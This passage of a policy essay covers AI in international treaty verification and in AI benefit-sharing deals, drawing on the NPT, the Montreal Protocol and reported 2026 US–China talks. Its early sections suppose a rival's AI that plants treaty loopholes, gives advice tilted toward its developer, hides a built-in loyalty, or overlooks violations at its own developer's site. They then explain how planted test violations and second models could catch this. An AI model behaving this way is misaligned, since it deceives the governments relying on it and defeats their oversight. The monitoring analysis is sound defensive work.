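A government that knows about this weakness may protect itself by refusing to sign. Suppose a country would gain 2 units from a treaty if the text is sound, but lose 18 if the other side's AI had planted a loophole that its own officials missed. The country should sign only if it thinks the chance of such a loophole is below 10%. With a model as good as its counterpart's, it might check the text, put the chance at 5%, and sign. With a much weaker model, it might put the chance at 15% and refuse. If the text was in fact sound, both sides would then lose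 a useful agreement. The stronger side therefore has some interest in the weaker side being able to check the text.

### Would a government trust a rival's AI?

The leader could offer its own AI to help a laggard study an agreement's terms or monitor compliance. A cautious government would accept only help it could check. Even an aligned system might give advice that favors its developer, and the laggard could not easily confirm that the advice was impartial.

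How much trust the help requires depends on the task.

| Help from the counterpart's AI | Can the recipient check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out a loophole in a draft | Mostly | Read the clause and work through the case |
| Reporting a violation | Mostly | Compare the records or send inspectors |
| Reporting that there are no violations | Partly | Plant test violations, or run a second model |
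| Advising what to concede | Hardly at all | Ask an independent adviser the same question |

People can examine the evidence for a reported violation, but they have no such evidence to examine when none is reported. If a treaty banned large training runs and the leader's AI reviewed power and chip records from 50 data centers, a report of no violations might mean that everyone had complied or that the AI had ignored its own developer's site.

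Inspectors could test for this by secretly adding false records that should set off an alarm. A system that ignored half of all violations would almost certainly fail, since it would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching ten planted violations in a row. But if it ignored violations at only one of the 50 sites, and the inspectors planted theirs at ten sites chosen at random, they would have only a 20% chance of including that site. They would do better to test every site, or to remove names and locations from the records so that the system couldn't identify their source.

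Each side could also run its own model on the same evidence. If each model missed 20% of violations and they made mistakes independently, both would miss only 4%. But if each wrongly flagged 5% of lawful sites, almost 10% of those sites would get at least one false alarm, so the parties would need people to settle disputes. Models trained on similar data may also miss the same violations, so a second model would help less than these numbers suggest.

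A laggard would not want to send its military records to a model running on servers in the leader's country. The parties could instead run the model on isolated computers that both had inspected, limit what it may report, and use a digital fingerprint to confirm that its weights are the ones they had tested. These steps would address leaks and secret replacement of the model, but would not rule out a secret loyalty built into it before testing began.

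For these reasons, AI seems better suited at first to narrow compliance tasks whose evidence people can examine than to advising a counterpart on strategy. A government still needs a capable model of its own, and people who can use it, to design the tests and judge the results. If it has neither, it must either trust the leader's reports that it is complying or insist on human inspectors, who are slower and whom the leader may be less willing to admit.

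## Can sharing AI help win cooperation?

A leader that wants other states to accept limits on AI can offer them AI help in return. Governments have made similar bargains, with mixed results on nuclear technology and very good results on the ozone layer. Bargains over AI are harder because the most useful help is either easy to withdraw, so recipients distrust the offer, or impossible to withdraw, so providers are reluctant to make it. As of early December 2026, no publicly known international agreement committed a government or company to such an exchange.

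### What each side would give

A country that lags in AI could promise not to train models above a certain size, admit inspectors to its data centers, or refuse to host another country's secret training run. Even a country without AI developers could offer that refusal, because anyone evading limits elsewhere needs land and electricity.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) presents conditional access as an answer to a collective action problem. All states may be better off if everyone follows common safety rules, but each has a reason to ignore them, especially if it fears they will hold back its AI industry. Suppose following a rule would cost a country $300 million a year but bring it only $50 million a year in safety benefits, because most of the benefit goes to other countries. It will refuse to sign up unless somebody offers it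 help worth at least $250 million a year.

Sharing could also make a race less intense, since a state that expects a good share of the benefits loses less by coming second. But Dennis and colleagues warn that if the shared technology narrows the gap, a rival that had given up could rejoin the race. Sharing revenue or medicines carries less of this risk than sharing the means to build better models.

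The leader also has less to offer as AI spreads. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, a laggard with its own chips can get most of what the leader offers by waiting. A treaty that exchanges permanent limits for access to this year's model is therefore a poor deal for the laggard. A better offer would include future models, or something that remains scarce, such as computing capacity.

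### Money, services, chips and weights

Dennis and colleagues divide sharing into three kinds: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. The table uses finer categories because a hosted model and downloadable weights both count as "access" but differ greatly in who controls them. Its entries are rough judgments.

| Help | Value to a laggard | Room for misuse | Can the provider withdraw it? |
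|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for staff, electricity and repairs, but cannot buy a model that is not for sale | Low, apart from theft and diversion | Only future payments |
| Patches and threat warnings | Protection that needs little AI expertise | Low once users have installed the patches | Only future ones |
| Use of a hosted model | Close to frontier ability, if staff can use it | Moderate, since the provider can monitor requests | Within minutes |
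| Rented computing capacity | Can run or train models of the user's choice | Moderate to high | Within minutes |
| Chips delivered to the country | The same, under local control | High | Hardly, though the provider can refuse replacements |
| Model weights | Full ability, if the country has the hardware | Highest, since users can remove safeguards | No |

Money is the most flexible of these and the easiest to share safely. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known proposal for sharing it. An AI company would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits it could not earn without an economically transformative breakthrough. If it pledged 20% of annual profits above $1 trillion, for example, it would donate $100 billion from a profit of $1.5 trillion.

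Companies might accept such a pledge now because they will probably never have to pay. If a company saw a 1% chance of owing $100 billion, the pledge would cost it $1 billion in expectation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Because the winner would give away part of its profits, firms would be competing for a smaller prize and would be less tempted to neglect safety.

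The clause pays too late to work well as payment for joining a treaty, though. A country that accepts limits today needs help with its defenses before a breakthrough makes some company enormously rich, and the clause pays only afterwards. It also binds companies rather than their home states, so a country that is behind in AI would have to trust a future government of the company's home state to let that much money leave.

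### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the usual model for offering technology in return for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five recognized nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

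Article IV did not specify how much help countries would get, when, or from whom. The IAEA's technical cooperation program has since helped countries use radiation to treat cancer, control insect pests and manage water. But its main fund depends on voluntary contributions, and its target in the early 2020s was only about €90 million a year, or €600,000 per country if split evenly among 150 countries. Countries got power reactors mostly through commercial sales and deals between governments, and only slightly more than 30 countries operate any.

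Suppliers also became more cautious after 1974, when India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries formed a group to coordinate their rules, and they have been especially reluctant to sell technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Many treaty members complain that this reluctance breaks the promise in Article IV. The group gave them further reason to complain in 2008, when it exempted India from a central rule and so allowed a country outside the treaty to buy reactors and fuel.

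About 190 states have joined the treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The technology promised in Article IV probably accounts for little of this success. Most members had no prospect of building a bomb, many wanted assurance that their neighbors would not build one, and some relied on a superpower for protection. Argentina and Brazil, which had ambitious nuclear programs, stayed out until the 1990s despite the promise. Dennis and colleagues cite Atoms for Peace, the American program that preceded the treaty, as a model for AI and describe "grand bargains" of this kind as successful. The record supports a weaker claim, that promised technology can make a treaty more acceptable to states that have other reasons to join.

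A separate deal with North Korea shows how such an exchange can collapse. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The oil often came late, and construction of the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted its plutonium program. Each side could point to the other's failures, and the reactors were never finished.

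AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that mostly make the exchange harder. A reactor cannot explode like a bomb, and inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. But the same AI model can serve both defenders and attackers, and copying its weights leaves the original untouched. AI also changes much faster, so a list of safe exports might need revision every few months. However, a provider that hosts an AI model can monitor every request, whereas a reactor supplier has to rely on periodic inspections.

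### Paying countries to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply. China and India still held back from joining, partly because they expected to make many more refrigerators and did not want to pay to replace the chemicals when rich countries had caused most of the damage so far.

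In 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries the agreed extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory could replace its old equipment for $2 million, or for $2.6 million with equipment that avoids CFCs, the fund would pay the $600,000 difference. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

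The fund delivered much more than Article IV did. By the early 2020s, richer countries had contributed over $4 billion, every UN member state had joined the protocol, and countries had phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that it originally set out to eliminate. It also helped that the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, that chemical companies had developed substitutes, and that everyone benefits from the ozone layer. But the timing of China's and India's decisions strongly suggests that the money mattered.

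The protocol's members also made the promise of money unusually credible. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. The protocol also recognizes that poorer countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the finance and technology, so donors cannot stop paying and still insist on full compliance. A country that cannot comply because the help has not arrived can notify the other members, who must consider its case before anyone can start non-compliance proceedings against it.

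Even this arrangement did not prevent all cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists caught the violation by sampling the air far from the factories, but no comparable measurement can detect a secret AI training run from a distance.

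CFCs had no military value, so a government could give them up without fearing domination by a neighbor that kept them. A government that gives up advanced AI might have that fear, and no fund can easily put a price on the security it would lose. But a fund could pay for narrower things, such as equipment that records what a data center's chips are doing, or staff to prepare for inspections. If these cost a country $4 million a year, the fund could cover them by paying that amount.

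The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions also have a counterpart in AI policy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal to certify states that enforce safety rules and to require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The paper also discusses sharing AI resources as an incentive for states far from the frontier. Using both would resemble the Protocol more closely than using either alone. But trade restrictions work only if certified states have something that the others can't get elsewhere.

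### Leverage against credibility

Suppose a country closes its own advanced AI program in return for five years' use of a leader's models. It loses 10 units of value by closing the program and gains 3 for each year of access. If access is certain to last all five years, the country gets 15 units in return for the 10 it loses, so it should accept.

Now suppose that before each year's help arrives, there is a 20% chance the provider will end the service for good. The expected help falls to about 8.1 units, so the country should refuse. It should accept only if the annual risk is below about 13%. After the American cutoff of June 2026, a cautious government might well expect a higher risk.

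Handing over the weights on the first day would solve this problem, but the provider would then have nothing left to withhold if the country could gain 10 units by restarting its program. With a hosted service, a country caught cheating after the first year would lose 12 units of future help, which is enough to deter it. After the third year, it would lose only 6, less than it could gain by cheating, so the provider would have to keep renewing the offer well before it ran out.

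The two sides' interests are less opposed than this suggests. A country that intends to comply can accept losing the help if it cheats, but it fears losing the help while it complies, for instance because of a trade dispute or a change of president. Dennis and colleagues similarly warn that leading states could go back on their promises, leaving recipients more vulnerable than before, or use the help for coercion. A good agreement would therefore make it easy to withdraw the help after a breach and hard otherwise, which requires someone other than the provider to decide whether a breach has occurred.

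### Ways to make the promise safer

The simplest remedy is a contract that guarantees service. It could list the grounds for suspension, require six months' notice except in emergencies, and let a panel chosen by both sides review every cutoff. The provider could also leave a deposit with a third country. If replacing the service would cost $40 million a year and take two years, a deposit of $80 million would compensate the recipient for an unjustified cutoff. But the money would arrive only after a hospital network, for example, had been harmed. A company's contract also cannot stop its government from ordering a suspension, so the home state would have to sign too.

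Joint hosting would give the recipient some physical control. The provider's model could run in a data center in a country that both sides trust, with encrypted weights and staff from both sides on site. If copying the weights or shutting down the system required both sides' consent, the provider could not end the service alone and the recipient could not take the model. The provider could still withhold newer versions from a recipient that broke the rules. This would give the provider useful leverage without disabling the recipient's defenses, which would keep working but slowly become outdated. The risks are that the host country might seize the data center, or that someone might steal the weights, which nobody could then take back.

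Researchers have proposed institutions that could run such a center. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to groups that AI developers serve poorly. It also suggests, more speculatively, that a legitimate channel for access could reduce instability between competing states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint effort under an international treaty, with a mechanism for sharing the benefits fairly among its members. It would select researchers partly through security checks, which might leave some countries with a share of the benefits but few of their own researchers in the project. A vote on the rules would be more valuable to those countries than another promise of access.

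Using several providers lowers the recipient's risk of a complete cutoff. If two providers each had an independent 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 4%. But two American companies are not independent, because one government order could stop both. Pairing an American provider with a Chinese one would be safer for the recipient, but would make it harder to secure limits on AI. If Washington offered help in return for inspections and Beijing offered similar help without them, many countries would choose Beijing's offer. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that rivalry between the two countries significantly affects how AI's benefits spread. Nuclear exporters formed their group partly to prevent buyers from shopping around for the weakest conditions.

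In a summary of the benefit-sharing report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that sharing defensive applications probably carries fewer risks than some other forms of sharing. A leader in AI could send patches, detect intrusions or look for signs of an outbreak in health data without giving anyone a powerful model they could misuse. It would still have to keep the details of a flaw secret until users had installed the patch.

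Leaders often have their own reasons to share defensive help. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, since debris threatens everyone. A promise to share such help is credible because the provider wants to keep it, but a threat to stop would not be very convincing for the same reason. Defensive help is therefore better for building trust than for winning major concessions. That is a reason to provide it without waiting for a treaty, and to reserve more valuable help, such as computing capacity, for countries that accept limits.

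### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November". China's State Council said "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

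The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control. Comparing test methods could help both countries, but it does not involve sharing the models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead with China. Experts VOA interviewed thought the governments might agree to notify each other of incidents but did not expect technological cooperation.

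Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. These reports describe only the leaders' meeting, so it is unclear whether the planned exchange took place as a separate session.

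In the military agreement, both sides promise restraint, and neither gets AI help in return. This suggests that rivals can agree on a limit without being offered anything extra when both want it and neither expects to lose much by it. They would give up much more by accepting a limit on training more capable models.

In the same week, Washington tightened access to computing capacity with a new rule that requires licenses for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centers in other countries. But it also means that a Malaysian company building a data center in Malaysia needs a license that an American competitor there does not. Washington could offer these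 countries easier licenses if they agreed to inspect their data centers, which would be a modest version of the exchange.

### The UN, development funds and the G20

The UN's talks include far more countries but have less power over the companies that own the models. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. According to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, the dialogue aims to shape future rules rather than produce a binding treaty, and a second meeting is due in New York in 2027. A UN-backed network for building AI skills and capacity also started in Geneva that month.

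The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, whose three-year term began in February (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The panel assesses evidence and has no models to distribute. Its November brief on capacity-building finds that access to AI is not enough without skills, data and effective institutions, according to the summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Countries also need to be able to test systems in their own languages, because some models' safety protections are easier to bypass in languages with little training data.

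Some money is available for this work. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). UNDP is also working with the Swiss-based DFINITY Foundation on software to reduce governments' reliance on American and Chinese technology, according to a Russian state outlet's summary of an Axios report (Sputnik, 2026, *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies*). Both are development programs, and neither is known to guarantee access to a frontier model or to require recipients to accept limits on AI in return.

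China is courting many of the same countries. Mills reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July with 29 signatories. Membership could become a route to Chinese models or computing capacity, but it does not by itself entitle a country to either. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI.

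Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek common AI standards. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said these should ensure "the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He did not say who would get access to what. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, his later proposal for a "Manchester Compact" covers human control, transparency from developers, independent assessment, and AI that benefits the public. He wants leaders to agree on it at their summit on November 27 and 28, 2027. The public-benefit part could become a promise to share frontier AI help, but so far it is only a broad aim.

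The G20 is a promising place to negotiate an exchange because it includes the United States and China as well as India, Brazil and Indonesia. But Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, so anything that needs his consent will probably have to start small. G20 leaders could promise prompt warnings, patches and help with repairs to any country that reports its serious AI incidents. Their countries would give up little and would learn about attacks that might reach them next.
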